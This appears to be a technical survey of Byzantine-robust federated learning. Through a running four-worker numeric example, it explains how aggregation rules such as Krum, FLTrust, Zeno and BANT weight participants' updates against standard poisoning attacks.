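# Learning per-worker aggregation weights for Byzantine-robust federated learning

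## Federated averaging, malicious workers and the role of weights

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or institutions that own it. A central server coordinates participants such as phones, hospitals or banks, which compute changes to the model on their own data and send back only those changes. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had mobile phones in mind, where the useful data includes everything a person types, including passwords.

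Because the server never sees the data behind an update, it cannot check directly that a participant did the work honestly. One participant that sends false updates, through malice or a fault, can spoil the model for everybody. Byzantine-robust federated learning is the study of training methods that work despite such participants. The term comes from distributed computing, where a Byzantine failure is one in which a machine may behave in any way. Most of these methods work by adjusting how much weight each participant's update gets. Older methods set the weights with a fixed formula, while a newer group treats them as unknowns and solves for them while the model trains.

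### One round of training

Write x for the model's parameters. At the start of a round the server sends x to a set of participants, or workers. Each worker trains on its own data, perhaps making several passes over it in small batches, and returns an update g_i. If the worker takes a single training step, g_i is the gradient of its loss, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If it takes several, g_i is the total change it made to the model, reversed in sign and divided by the step size. The server then computes

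x_new = x − γ (w_1 g_1 + w_2 g_2 + … + w_n g_n)

where γ is the model step size and w_i is the aggregation weight of worker i. In federated averaging (FedAvg), the method of McMahan and colleagues, w_i is the worker's share of the training data, so a worker with 500 of 10,000 examples gets 0.05. These weights are non-negative and sum to one. Mathematicians call the set of all such weight vectors the simplex.

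McMahan and colleagues listed corrupted updates among the troubles of a real deployment and left them outside the scope of their work.

### The threat model

A Byzantine worker may send any vector. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, also assume that it has full knowledge of the system, including the server's aggregation rule and the other workers' updates, and that it can collude with other Byzantine workers. The server is honest but does not know which workers are Byzantine. Later authors mostly keep these assumptions, which are deliberately harsh because a defence that holds against an attacker with full knowledge also holds against a weaker one or a phone with a broken sensor.

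Authors differ on whether the attackers may change from round to round. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, fix the set of Byzantine workers for the whole of training and argue that convergence to the optimum is impossible otherwise. Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2025), in *Trial and Trust*, let the set change in every round, which they can do because their server holds some trusted data.

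Under this threat model a plain average has no protection, and Blanchard and colleagues proved it in one line. Suppose the weights are fixed in advance and none is zero. A Byzantine worker n that wants the weighted sum to equal some vector U sends

g_n = (U − w_1 g_1 − … − w_{n−1} g_{n−1}) / w_n

and everything except U cancels. No choice of constant non-zero weights helps. The server could set w_n to zero, but as they point out, it would first have to find out which worker is Byzantine.

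### A four-worker example

Take a model with two parameters that starts at x = (0, 0), with γ = 0.5 and four workers. Worker i has the loss f_i(x) = ½‖x − a_i‖², half the squared distance to a point a_i that stands for its data:

- a_1 = (1, 0.5)
- a_2 = (1, −0.5)
- a_3 = (0.5, 0)
- a_4 = (1, 0)

The gradient of f_i is x − a_i, so at the start an honest worker sends −a_i. Workers 1 to 3 are honest and send (−1, −0.5), (−1, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0). Worker 4 is Byzantine and sends (1, 0), the reverse of its true gradient (−1, 0).

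To measure progress, let the trial loss be f̂(x) = ½‖x − (1, 0)‖², which stands for the model's loss on a small trusted dataset that the server holds. This loss starts at 0.5.

With equal weights of ¼, the weighted sum is (−0.375, 0), the model moves to (0.1875, 0), and the trial loss falls only to 0.330. If the server could identify and drop worker 4 and average the other three, the sum would be (−0.833, 0), the model would move to (0.417, 0), and the trial loss would fall to 0.170. Worker 4's reversed gradient roughly halves the progress, even though its length is ordinary.

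Worker 4 could have done more damage. By the formula above, it can make the average equal U = (10, 0) by sending (42.5, 0). The model then jumps to (−5, 0) and the trial loss rises to 18. Averaging puts no limit on how far worker 4 can move the model.

### Fixed rules, read as weights

Constant weights fail, so the weights must depend on the updates received. The classical robust rules base them on geometry alone, giving little or no weight to updates far from the others.

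Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, is the most drastic because it gives one update a weight of one and all the others a weight of zero. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where f is the number of Byzantine workers the server is meant to tolerate. It then selects the update with the smallest total. If the total included the distances to all the updates, one colluder could send a huge vector that moves the centre of the group far away, and a second could send an update exactly at the displaced centre and have it selected.

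Krum's guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n, which means at least five workers for one attacker, so the four-worker example has one too few. In that example, workers 1, 2 and 3 tie with a score of 0.5, and worker 4 scores 2.25. Krum breaks the tie by choosing the lowest-numbered worker, worker 1, and the trial loss drops to 0.156. This is lower than the loss with the honest average, but only for one round. If worker 4 keeps flipping its sign, Krum keeps choosing worker 1, and the model settles at a_1 with a trial loss of 0.125. The average of the three honest workers would settle at (0.833, 0), with a trial loss of 0.014.

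The geometric median spreads the weight more evenly among workers. It is the point with the smallest sum of unsquared distances to all the updates. In *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019) compute it by repeated averaging. Their method starts from a guess, weights each worker by one over its distance to the guess, and uses the weighted average as the next guess. Three to five repetitions gave a good answer in their experiments. Each worker's final weight is proportional to its share of the data divided by its distance from the answer. When the shares are equal, weight times distance is the same for every worker, so an update a thousand times farther away has no more influence than a near one.

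The formula fails if the answer lands exactly on a worker's update, because the distance is then zero. Pillutla and colleagues prevent this by setting a small minimum distance. In the example, the geometric median is exactly worker 3's update, (−0.5, 0), which lies inside the triangle that the other three form. Worker 3 therefore gets almost all the weight, and the trial loss falls to 0.281.

*A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Zhao, Yu and Wan, 2024) proposes a rule between the average and the geometric median. When workers have equal amounts of data, a worker within distance T of the rule's output gets weight 1 before rescaling, and a worker farther away gets T/distance. A very large T gives the average, and a very small T gives the geometric median. With T = 1, the example again ends at (−0.5, 0), but the honest workers now have weights of 0.27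 each and worker 4 has 0.18. Very different weights can therefore produce the same step, which is a reason for caution when using a plot of learned weights to judge which workers are malicious. Researchers are still proposing fixed rules of this general kind, such as the one in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026).

Two popular rules, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, do not give each worker a single weight. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed both in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. The first takes the median of each parameter separately. The second discards a set fraction of the largest and smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest. Under either rule, a worker's value can be used for one parameter and excluded for the next. In the example, the median and the trimmed mean with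 one value removed at each end both return (−0.75, 0). The first coordinate comes from worker 3 and one of workers 1 and 2, with worker 4 excluded. The second comes from workers 3 and 4, which both sent a zero.

| Rule | Weights of workers 1 to 4 | Combined update | Trial loss after one round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform average | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | (−0.375, 0) | 0.330 |
| Average of the honest three | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0 | (−0.833, 0) | 0.170 |
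| Krum, f = 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | (−1, −0.5) | 0.156 |
| Geometric median | 0, 0, 1, 0 | (−0.5, 0) | 0.281 |
| Huber rule, T = 1 | 0.27, 0.27, 0.27, 0.18 | (−0.5, 0) | 0.281 |
| Coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean | no single weight | (−0.75, 0) | 0.195 |

### Honest workers that look like attackers

All these rules treat an update's distance from the others as a sign that the worker is malicious. That is reasonable when every worker draws its data from the same source, because honest updates then differ only by sampling noise. But federated data is usually heterogeneous, meaning that its distribution differs between workers. One hospital may see mostly elderly patients, for example, and one phone's owner may write in two languages. These differences make honest updates diverge even without an attack.

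*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives a toy example in which robust aggregation rules fail badly even though no worker is malicious. An odd number of workers each hold the value +1 or −1, split as evenly as possible, so the true average is close to 0. Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median all return +1 or −1, effectively discarding nearly half of the workers.

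The same authors then trained a digit classifier with 20 workers and no attackers, on data in which some digits were much rarer than others and the workers held different digits. Plain averaging reached 98.75% accuracy. Krum reached 89.90%, the geometric median 82.60% and the coordinate-wise median 80.36%, which corresponds to learning only the two or three most common digits. When the workers' data came from the same distribution, every rule scored above 97%. Larger batches do not fix the accuracy loss, because the differences between workers are not noise that averages out.

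Heterogeneity also helps an attacker hide. In the mimic attack, from the same paper, every Byzantine worker copies the update of one honest worker. No filter can remove the copies without risking removing the honest worker's update too, and that worker's data gets far too much influence. With 5 Byzantine workers among 25, accuracy fell to 37% with Krum and 64% with the coordinate-wise median, while averaging with no defense reached 93%.

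Some fixed rules perform much better. Centred clipping, which shortens distant updates instead of discarding them, reached 98.78% accuracy in the test without attackers and 91.53% under mimicry. Bucketing, the remedy proposed in the same paper, averages the updates in small random groups before applying a robust rule. With groups of size s, the variance between honest groups falls by a factor of s. However, one Byzantine worker contaminates its whole group's average, so the share of bad inputs can grow by the same factor.

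Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, also point out that even if every attacker is filtered out, the honest workers' combined data may contain many examples of one label and few of another. Equal weights don't correct this imbalance, which they give as a reason to let the honest workers' weights vary too.

### Why the rules need an honest majority

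An aggregation rule that judges users by comparing them with the group needs most of them to be honest. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) contains a short proof. Suppose half of the users report data that points to the answer −1 and the other half report data that points to +1. If up to half of the users may be Byzantine, either half could be the honest one. A rule with a guarantee would then have to return a number close to both −1 and +1, which is impossible.

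The guarantees weaken well before that point. Pillutla and colleagues use a classical bound for the geometric median, which limits its error to at most 2(1 − θ)/(1 − 2θ) times the distance from the target to the farthest honest update, where θ is the corrupted share of the weight. That factor is 3 when a quarter of the weight is corrupt and 11 at 45%. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) gives an error factor of 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)) for a slightly altered Krum that scores each update against its n − f nearest, including itself. With n = 100 workers, this factor rises from 6.75 for f = 10 attackers to 153 for f = 49.

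Heterogeneity among honest workers reduces the tolerable fraction of Byzantine workers to below one half. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) proved in *Robust Distributed Learning* that the limit is 1/(2 + B²), where B measures how fast the disagreement among honest gradients grows with the size of their average. When B = 1, the limit is one third.

The proof with the two camps assumes that the server has no information except what the workers report. With a little trusted data, the server can choose between the camps by testing which answer fits that data. This is how Molodtsov and colleagues can require only one honest worker in each round.

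### The standard attacks

Experiments in this field draw on a small stock of attacks, which range from crude to carefully hidden.

- Label flipping: the worker trains on wrong labels and sends the resulting update. It needs no knowledge of the other workers.
- Sign flipping: the worker sends the reverse of its true gradient, as worker 4 does above. Parsa and colleagues call it the inverse-gradient attack.
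- Random gradients: the worker sends noise.
- Inner product manipulation (IPM): all the Byzantine workers send a negative multiple of the honest average.
- A Little Is Enough (ALIE): the Byzantine workers send roughly the honest average, shifted in each coordinate by an amount within the normal spread of honest updates.

IPM comes from *Fall of Empires* (2019), which shows that a small multiple can be enough to make Krum select the forged vector. Molodtsov and colleagues multiply the average by −0.5, while *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) uses −0.1. At −0.5, worker 4 in the example would send (0.417, 0), and the trial loss after plain averaging would be 0.273. This does less harm than flipping the sign, but the forged update lies closer to the honest ones.

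*A Little Is Enough* (2019) introduced the last attack in the list, along with a version for attackers who see only the data of the workers they control. Suppose worker 4 takes the average of the three honest updates and adds one standard deviation in each coordinate. It sends about (−0.60, 0.41), which is inside the range of the honest values in both coordinates. The altered Krum from *Fixing by Mixing* picks this update ahead of all three honest ones. Under a plain average, the trial loss falls to 0.189, compared with 0.158 if worker 4 had been honest.

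A loss of 0.03 in one round can add up because the attacker can push the same way every time. Karimireddy and colleagues proved in their 2021 paper that any rule without a memory of earlier rounds can be left with a permanent error proportional to the fraction of attackers and the variance of honest gradients. They address this with momentum. Each worker sends a running average of its gradients, which reduces the noise and makes a steady bias stand out. Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li (2018), in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent*, had earlier tracked each worker's average throughout training and expelled any worker that strayed too far, permanently setting its weight to zero.

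### Scores and optimised weights

Besides comparing updates with one another, the server can measure how an update changes a loss or how well it agrees with a gradient the server trusts. It can turn these measurements into weights in two ways. The first, used in FLTrust and BANT, is to compute a trust score for each worker with a fixed formula and convert that score into the worker's weight. The second, weight optimisation, is to choose all the weights together in each round by approximately solving a minimisation problem, so that the weights depend on the combined effect of the updates. AutoBANT uses a trial loss for this, and FedLAW uses the losses that the workers report.

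## Trust scores that rate each worker separately

A trust score rates one worker's update against a reference that the server picks, usually a loss or gradient computed on the server's own data. Other workers' updates affect that worker's weight only when the server later ranks the scores or divides each one by their sum.

### Ranking updates by the drop in trial loss

An obvious test is to try each update on its own and see whether the model improves. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, built a defence on this test. For each worker, the server computes

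score_i = f̂(x) − f̂(x − γ g_i) − ρ‖g_i‖²

where f̂ is the trial loss and ρ is a small positive constant. The server then discards the b workers with the lowest scores and averages the other n − b with equal weights. A worker's score therefore decides only whether its update counts, not how much.

The server must choose b at least as large as the number of Byzantine workers, but only one worker has to be honest. The best update overall then scores at least as well as the best honest one, the second best at least as well as the second-best honest one, and so on for every update the server keeps. A forged update therefore survives only if it scores at least as well as the honest update of the same rank, and Xie and colleagues regard such an update as harmless.

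The server also draws new trial examples each round after the updates arrive, so an attacker cannot fit its update to those examples.

The last term of the score penalises large updates, on the reasoning that a small faulty update does less damage and is easier for the correct ones to cancel. In theory, ρ should be larger when the loss is not convex, but too large a value outweighs the measured drop in the loss. In the four-worker example with ρ = 0.0005, the value used in the *Zeno* experiments, workers 1 and 2 score 0.343, worker 3 scores 0.219 and worker 4 scores −0.626. Setting b = 1 then removes worker 4 and gives the honest average, with a trial loss of 0.170. With ρ = 4, an unreasonably large value, worker 4 outranks workers 1 and 2 because its update is shorter than theirs, and the server discards one of those two instead.

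Choosing b is harder, because the number of attackers is unknown. If b is too small, forged updates enter the average with full weight, and if it is too large, the server discards honest updates in every round, even when there is no attack. In the example, b = 2 removes worker 3 along with worker 4. The trial loss then falls to 0.125, but only because the two remaining updates happen to complement each other.

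### Comparing directions with a trusted gradient

*FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) uses graded weights instead of a ranking, and bases them on the direction of each worker's update instead of the loss. The server trains on its own small dataset, as a worker would, to get an update g_0. Cao and colleagues suggest about 100 examples, which the operator can collect and label by hand. Google, for instance, had employees type on its Gboard keyboard to create such data.

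Each worker's score is the cosine of the angle between its update and the server's, with negative values replaced by zero:

score_i = max(0, ⟨g_i, g_0⟩ / (‖g_i‖ ‖g_0‖))

The server then stretches or shrinks every update to the length of g_0 and takes the average, weighted by the scores:

x_new = x − γ · Σ score_i (‖g_0‖/‖g_i‖) g_i / Σ score_i

The cut-off at zero excludes updates that point away from the trusted direction. Without the cut-off, negative scores would also shrink the sum in the denominator, and enough of them could bring that sum close to zero and make the step very large.

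The rescaling stops an attacker from dominating the average with a very long update. It also lengthens short updates. Cao and colleagues defend this by arguing that short updates are more likely to be honest.

In the example, the server's gradient at the start is (−1, 0). The updates from workers 1 and 2 point 27 degrees to either side of it and score 0.894 each. Worker 3's update points in the same direction as the gradient and scores 1, while worker 4's points in the opposite direction and scores 0. After rescaling, the weighted average is (−0.932, 0), the model moves to (0.466, 0), and the trial loss falls to 0.143.

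This beats the honest average, which gave 0.170, but it does so because the step is longer. Worker 3's update has length 0.5, so the rescaling doubles it. In terms of the original updates, the weights are 0.287, 0.287, 0.717 and 0, which add up to 1.29 and so lie outside the simplex.

The server's own gradient would have done better still, with a loss of 0.125, as expected when gradients are judged by trial loss. Cao and colleagues nevertheless leave g_0 out of the average because it would always have a score of 1, and a gradient from a hundred possibly unrepresentative examples would then outweigh those of the honest workers. *Federated Art Chase* (2026), which applies FLTrust to the fine-tuning of an image classifier, has the server apply its own update only if every worker scores zero.

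*Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) criticises the score for reducing an update's influence without correcting its direction. Worker 1's update is still 27 degrees off after FLTrust processes it. When the cosine is negative, the server discards the whole update, including any part that might be useful.

### When honest data disagrees with the trusted data

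That last objection matters most when the workers' data differ, as two more rounds of the example show. After the first FLTrust round the model is at (0.466, 0), close to worker 3's own optimum at (0.5, 0). Worker 3's gradient is now tiny, but it still points towards the trial optimum at (1, 0), so it scores 1 and the server enlarges it sixteenfold. The model moves to (0.690, 0). Worker 3's honest gradient then points back towards (0.5, 0), away from the trial optimum, so from the third round on its score is zero and the server treats it exactly as it treats the attacker.

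The model then moves toward (1, 0), where the trial loss is zero, although the honest workers' average loss is lowest at (0.833, 0). A score based on the drop in trial loss has the same result, because worker 3's update raises the trial loss once the model's first coordinate passes 0.5. Trusted data protects the server from a hostile majority, but it also prevents the server from using information in honest workers' data that the trusted data does not reflect.

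The cosine also becomes less reliable late in training. *Secure-CHG* (2026) points out that the honest updates average to nearly zero near convergence. The direction of that average is then mostly noise, and an honest update is about as likely to have a negative cosine with it as a positive one. This argument is about the workers' average, but a gradient on the server's data also shrinks near a minimum. In the example, at (0.9, 0), the server's gradient has length 0.1, while the gradients of workers 1 and 2 still have sideways components of size 0.5, so their scores have fallen from 0.894 to 0.196.

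One response is to compare each worker only with a reference that resembles it. *FoggyTrust* (Rassou and Gonzalez, 2026) moves the FLTrust calculation from the central server to fog nodes, which are local servers that each handle a group of devices with similar data. A second level then combines the groups' results with optimisers designed for differing data. This helps if the data within each group really is similar, but the operator must also trust the local servers.

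### Testing how workers respond

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RECESS Vaccine for Federated Learning*, use no trusted data. Their server tests each worker by sending it a made-up aggregate and watching how it reacts. The server makes this test gradient by scaling the worker's previous update to length 1 and adding a little noise to its direction. The worker applies the test gradient to its model as it would a normal aggregate, trains again and returns a new update.

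Write S_i for the cosine between the test gradient and the new update g_i. The server computes an abnormality α_i:

- if S_i is negative, α_i = −S_i ‖g_i‖
- otherwise, α_i = −S_i / ‖g_i‖

A worker's abnormality is positive if its update points against the test gradient and negative if it points in the same direction. The longer an opposing update is, the larger its abnormality.

The server keeps a running score T_i for each worker, which starts at 1 and changes by −0.1 α_i after a test. A worker whose score reaches zero is out for good. Increases come only after a spell of good behaviour, for example ten rounds in a row, so that an attacker cannot quickly buy back trust. The weights are

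w_i = exp(T_i) / Σ exp(T_j)

This scheme excludes workers slowly. Suppose one of four workers fails a test with S = −1 and an update of length 1, while the other three workers' scores stay at 1. The failing worker's score drops to 0.9, and its weight drops only from 0.25 to 0.232. It takes ten such failures to exclude the worker, and after nine its weight is still 0.119. The slow exclusion protects honest workers with unusual data, whom Yan and colleagues say FLTrust discards.

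However, the test measures consistency, not usefulness. Yan and colleagues consider attackers that compute their updates by solving an optimisation problem over the honest updates. They argue that the attackers' updates vary more than honest ones when the server perturbs its inputs.

A worker that only flips the sign of its gradient is perfectly consistent. In the example, worker 4 has sent (1, 0), so its test gradient is also (1, 0), ignoring the noise. Applying it moves the model to (−0.5, 0), where the true gradient is (−1.5, 0), and worker 4 flips this to (1.5, 0). The cosine with the test gradient is 1 and the abnormality is −0.67, which counts as good behaviour. Honest worker 1 does better, with −1.62, but neither worker looks suspicious. Without a trusted loss or gradient, the server cannot tell which of two steady directions reduces the loss.

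### BANT: the loss drop as a weight

BANT ("Byzantines ANTidote") sets each worker's weight using the size of the quantity that Zeno measures. The server starts with w_i = 1/n for every worker. Molodtsov and colleagues define each round as follows.

1. For every worker, the server computes the drop in trial loss from that worker's update alone, θ_i = f̂(x) − f̂(x − γ g_i).
2. It replaces negative drops with zero and divides by the total, which gives each worker a share p_i = max(θ_i, 0) / Σ max(θ_j, 0).
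3. If no update lowers the trial loss, the total is zero, and the server falls back on p_i = 1/n.
4. It mixes the share with the worker's previous weight: w_i = (1 − β) w_i,old + β p_i.
5. It moves the model with only those updates that lower the trial loss: x_new = x − γ Σ w_i g_i, where the sum runs over workers with θ_i > 0.

Step 5 restricts the updates with an indicator, which multiplies an update by 1 if the update lowers the trial loss and by 0 otherwise, whatever the worker's weight. The parameter β is the momentum on the weights. With β = 1, earlier weights have no effect, and with smaller values their effect lasts longer.

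Unlike Zeno, BANT does not require the server to guess the number of attackers. It also needs no penalty on update size, because step 1 tries each update at its full length, and an update that overshoots badly raises the trial loss. In the example, an update passes only if its full step lands within distance 1 of the trial optimum, so even an update that points straight at the optimum must be shorter than 4.

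With β = 1, the example works out like this:

| Worker | Model after its update alone | Trial loss there | Drop θ_i | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.25) | 0.156 | 0.344 | 0.379 |
| 2 | (0.5, −0.25) | 0.156 | 0.344 | 0.379 |
| 3 | (0.25, 0) | 0.281 | 0.219 | 0.241 |
| 4 | (−0.5, 0) | 1.125 | −0.625 | 0 |

The weighted sum is (−0.879, 0), the model moves to (0.440, 0), and the trial loss falls to 0.157. This loss is slightly lower than with the honest average because some weight has shifted from worker 3, whose short update reduces the loss less, to workers 1 and 2.

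Using the drop in the loss instead of the loss itself makes a practical difference. *FedLBW* (Kundroo, Singh and Kim, 2026) uses the loss itself, weighting each worker by one over the loss of its returned model on a small server dataset. The method is designed for uneven data and unreliable wireless connections, not for attacks. In the example, it gives weights of 0.371, 0.371, 0.206 and 0.052 and a trial loss of 0.182, so worker 4 keeps about 5% of the weight.

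Under inverse-loss weighting, the attacker's share depends on the general level of the loss. Adding 10 to the trial loss everywhere raises worker 4's weight to 0.234, almost an equal share. BANT's weights do not change, because the constant cancels in the subtraction.

### What momentum protects and what it leaks

Honest workers compute their gradients on small random batches, so their gradients occasionally raise the trial loss by chance. Molodtsov and colleagues add momentum so that a worker's earlier good updates still count in a bad round. They set β = 0.5 in their experiments.

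The indicator limits this protection, because the server ignores any update that raises the trial loss, even if it comes from an honest worker with a large weight from earlier rounds. Momentum helps a worker whose update lowers the loss only a little. Suppose such a worker had a weight of 0.25 and its share this round is close to zero. Without momentum, its update would hardly count, but with β = 0.5 it keeps a weight of about 0.125. Momentum also stops a worker from gaining nearly all the weight through one lucky batch, since half of each weight comes from earlier rounds.

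Momentum slows an honest worker's recovery after a round in which its update fails. A worker with a steady weight of 0.25 drops to 0.125 in that round. If its share returns to 0.25 in the next round, its weight rises only to 0.188, while without momentum it would return to 0.25 immediately.

The same memory also helps an attacker. With β = 0.5 and equal starting weights, the weights in the example become 0.315, 0.315, 0.246 and 0.125. Worker 4 still has a weight of 0.125 even though it has just sent the reverse of its gradient. Without the indicator, the server would apply the reversed gradient with that weight, and the trial loss would be 0.236.

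With the indicator, the server blocks worker 4's update but does not redistribute its weight to the other workers, so the weights in use add up to only 0.875. The model therefore takes a shorter step, to (0.376, 0), and the trial loss is 0.195 instead of the 0.157 that BANT reaches without momentum. If worker 4 keeps flipping the sign of its update, its weight halves every round, to 0.063 and then 0.031, and the step soon returns to nearly full length.

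A more careful attacker can use the saved weight by behaving well for some rounds and then sending an update that lowers the trial loss very slightly. The update's new share is almost zero, but it passes the indicator, so the server applies it with about half of the attacker's old weight. The update can do harm that the trial loss does not measure. Molodtsov and colleagues acknowledge that momentum lets Byzantine workers retain weight during attacks and give this as a reason for their second method, AutoBANT.

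The fallback also lets workers with low weights regain some weight. When no update lowers the trial loss, the indicator blocks all of them and the model does not change, but the weights drift towards equality. In such a round, worker 4's weight would rise from 0.125 to 0.188. An attacker cannot cause this alone, since every honest update must also fail to lower the loss, but such rounds become more likely near convergence, when honest gradients are mostly noise.

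If the trial loss is convex, the indicator guarantees that the combined update cannot raise it. The model's new position is a weighted average of the positions that each accepted update would have reached alone and the old position, which takes any unused weight. Each accepted update alone would lower the trial loss, and a convex loss at a weighted average of points is never higher than the weighted average of the losses at those points. A neural network's loss is not convex, so two updates that each lower the trial loss can raise it when combined. The convergence theorem for BANT covers only convex trial losses.

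### Replacing the loss drop with a gradient

BANT requires the server to evaluate the trial loss once for every worker in every round. Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov (2026), in *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization*, avoid this in a successor called Grad-BANT. The server computes a single gradient of the trial loss and scores each update by

θ_i = ⟨∇f̂(x), g_i⟩ − (Lγ/2)‖g_i‖²

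where L bounds how fast the gradient of the trial loss can change. The normalisation, the momentum, the fallback and the indicator are the same as in BANT.

If the gradient of the loss is L-Lipschitz, γθ_i is a lower bound on the drop in trial loss that BANT measures. A positive score therefore guarantees that applying that worker's update alone would lower the trial loss.

The penalty on length is essential because, with the inner product alone, an attacker could take nearly all the weight by sending a very long vector only slightly aligned with the trusted direction. FLTrust prevents this by rescaling, and Grad-BANT does so with the second term.

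In the example, L = 1 and the bound is exact, so Grad-BANT gives the same weights as BANT. However, the server has to know L, and for a neural network the server can only estimate it. If the server used L = 4 in the example, workers 1 and 2 would each score −0.25, and the server would discard them and use only worker 3, whose update is short. The trial loss with β = 1 would then be 0.281.

Using inner products also lets workers compress their updates. In Grad-BANT, each worker multiplies its update by a random matrix and sends the much shorter result. These matrices, known as Johnson–Lindenstrauss transforms, approximately preserve inner products, while sending a random selection of coordinates does not preserve them reliably. On an image task where 60% of workers flipped labels, Shestakov and colleagues compressed messages to a tenth of their full size and reached 83.8% accuracy with one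 of these matrices, compared with 54.6% with random coordinates.

### Comparing what the models predict

Two models can have similar losses and still make different predictions. Molodtsov and colleagues offer a third method, SimBANT, that looks at the predictions. For each worker, the server applies the update to a copy of the model and runs it on the trial data. It does the same with its own update g_0 and measures how similar the two sets of outputs are. With m(x) for the outputs of model x on the trial data, the weights are

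w_i = (1 − β) w_i,old + β s_i / Σ s_j, where s_i = sim(m(x − γ g_i), m(x − γ g_0))

The similarity function depends on the task. For a yes-or-no diagnosis from heart recordings, it is one minus the absolute difference between the two outputs. For images in ten classes, Molodtsov and colleagues use the correct labels as the reference instead of the server's model, and take the cosine between the model's output and the label. They also sharpen the outputs until nearly all the probability falls on one class, so the similarity is close to 1 for a correct prediction and close to 0 for a wrong one. Its average over the trial set is therefore roughly the model's accuracy.

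SimBANT has no indicator, and neither of these similarities can be negative, so the server nearly always gives a Byzantine worker some weight and applies its update. If six attackers produced models with 10% accuracy and four honest workers produced models with 90%, the attackers would together still get about 14% of the weight. All the models also start the round from the same x, so an update that changes only a few predictions loses hardly any weight. Molodtsov and colleagues tested SimBANT experimentally but offer no convergence theory for it. SimBANT can't be applied to the running example, which has no predictions to compare.

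*When Does Trust Help?* (Tusar and Sazid, 2026) combines several such comparisons in a defence for systems that detect network intrusions. Its score, RepGuard, is a weighted sum of three quantities measured on trusted data: the similarity between the internal features of the worker's model and those of a model the server trained, the similarity between the two models' outputs, and the accuracy of the worker's model. If the server expects at most f attackers among N workers, it selects the N − 2f workers with the highest scores and combines their updates with its own.

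The tests mainly used a backdoor attack, which trains the model to misclassify any input that carries a certain trigger and to classify other inputs normally. With a faint trigger, the backdoor worked on 10% of inputs under RepGuard, 23% under FLTrust and 40% under plain averaging. With a trigger four times as strong, it worked almost every time under all three.

In a separate test, adding a check that used the attacker's exact trigger cut the attack's success rate from 49% to 12%. A real server does not know the trigger, and clean trial data does not contain it, so a score on that data can miss a backdoor however finely it compares the models. The server's own update, which FLTrust leaves out, seems to have been the most useful of the ordinary components. Removing it raised the success rate from 49% to 71%, although results varied widely across the six runs.

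### Errors that cancel

The table collects the results for one round of the example. For FLTrust, the weights apply to the rescaled updates.

| Method | Weights of workers 1 to 4 | Trial loss after one round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zeno, b = 1 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333, 0 | 0.170 |
| Zeno, b = 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.125 |
| FLTrust | 0.321, 0.321, 0.359, 0 | 0.143 |
| BANT, β = 1 | 0.379, 0.379, 0.241, 0 | 0.157 |
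| BANT, β = 0.5 | 0.315, 0.315, 0.246, 0.125 (blocked) | 0.195 |
| Inverse loss (FedLBW) | 0.371, 0.371, 0.206, 0.052 | 0.182 |

All the trust-score defences in the table keep worker 4's update out of the model. They differ in how they divide the weight among the honest workers, and BANT's division could be better. Worker 1's update alone leads to (0.5, 0.25) and worker 2's to (0.5, −0.25). BANT gives each a lower score for being off by 0.25 in the second coordinate, but these errors cancel when the updates are combined. An equal mixture of the two leads to (0.5, 0), with a trial loss of 0.125, lower than either achieves alone. BANT still gives 24% of the weight to worker 3, whose update would be worth using only if the errors did not cancel.

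The algebra shows what is missing. For the trial loss in the example,

f̂(x − γ Σ w_i g_i) = f̂(x) − γ Σ w_i ⟨∇f̂(x), g_i⟩ + (γ²/2) Σ_i Σ_j w_i w_j ⟨g_i, g_j⟩

The double sum has a term for every pair of workers. A score that rates worker 1 alone can include ⟨g_1, g_1⟩, the squared length of that worker's update, but not ⟨g_1, g_2⟩, which determines whether the errors of workers 1 and 2 cancel or add up.

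If worker 2 sent an exact copy of worker 1's update, the scores and weights from Zeno, FLTrust and BANT would stay the same. But the sideways errors would now add up, and the trial loss would rise from 0.157 to 0.175 under BANT with β = 1, and from 0.143 to 0.153 under FLTrust. Zeno with b = 2, which found the best pair in the original example, would still keep the two copies, with a trial loss of 0.156. The server has to test the updates in combination to distinguish these cases.

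## Choosing weights by minimising a loss on trusted server data

To judge updates in combination, the server can look for the weights that make the next model as good as possible on its trial data. Write

x⁺(w) = x − γ (w_1 g_1 + w_2 g_2 + … + w_n g_n)

for the trial point, which is the model that the weights w would produce. In each round the server approximately solves

minimise f̂(x⁺(w)) over the weights w

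and then moves the model to the trial point it has found. The problem has only n unknowns, one for each worker, even if the model has millions of parameters. The trial point depends linearly on the weights, so a convex trial loss gives a convex problem, and a descent method cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. A neural network's loss offers no such assurance.

If the weights must lie on the simplex, the honest average is one of the candidates. In the four-worker example, its weight vector is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0). The exact solution therefore has a trial loss no higher than that of the honest average, whatever the attackers send. The server does not need to know which workers are honest or how many of them are.

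### How the loss responds to one weight

Raising w_i by a small amount ε moves the trial point by −γεg_i. The change in trial loss is the inner product of this movement with the gradient of the loss at the trial point, so

∂f̂(x⁺(w)) / ∂w_i = −γ ⟨g_i, ∇f̂(x⁺(w))⟩

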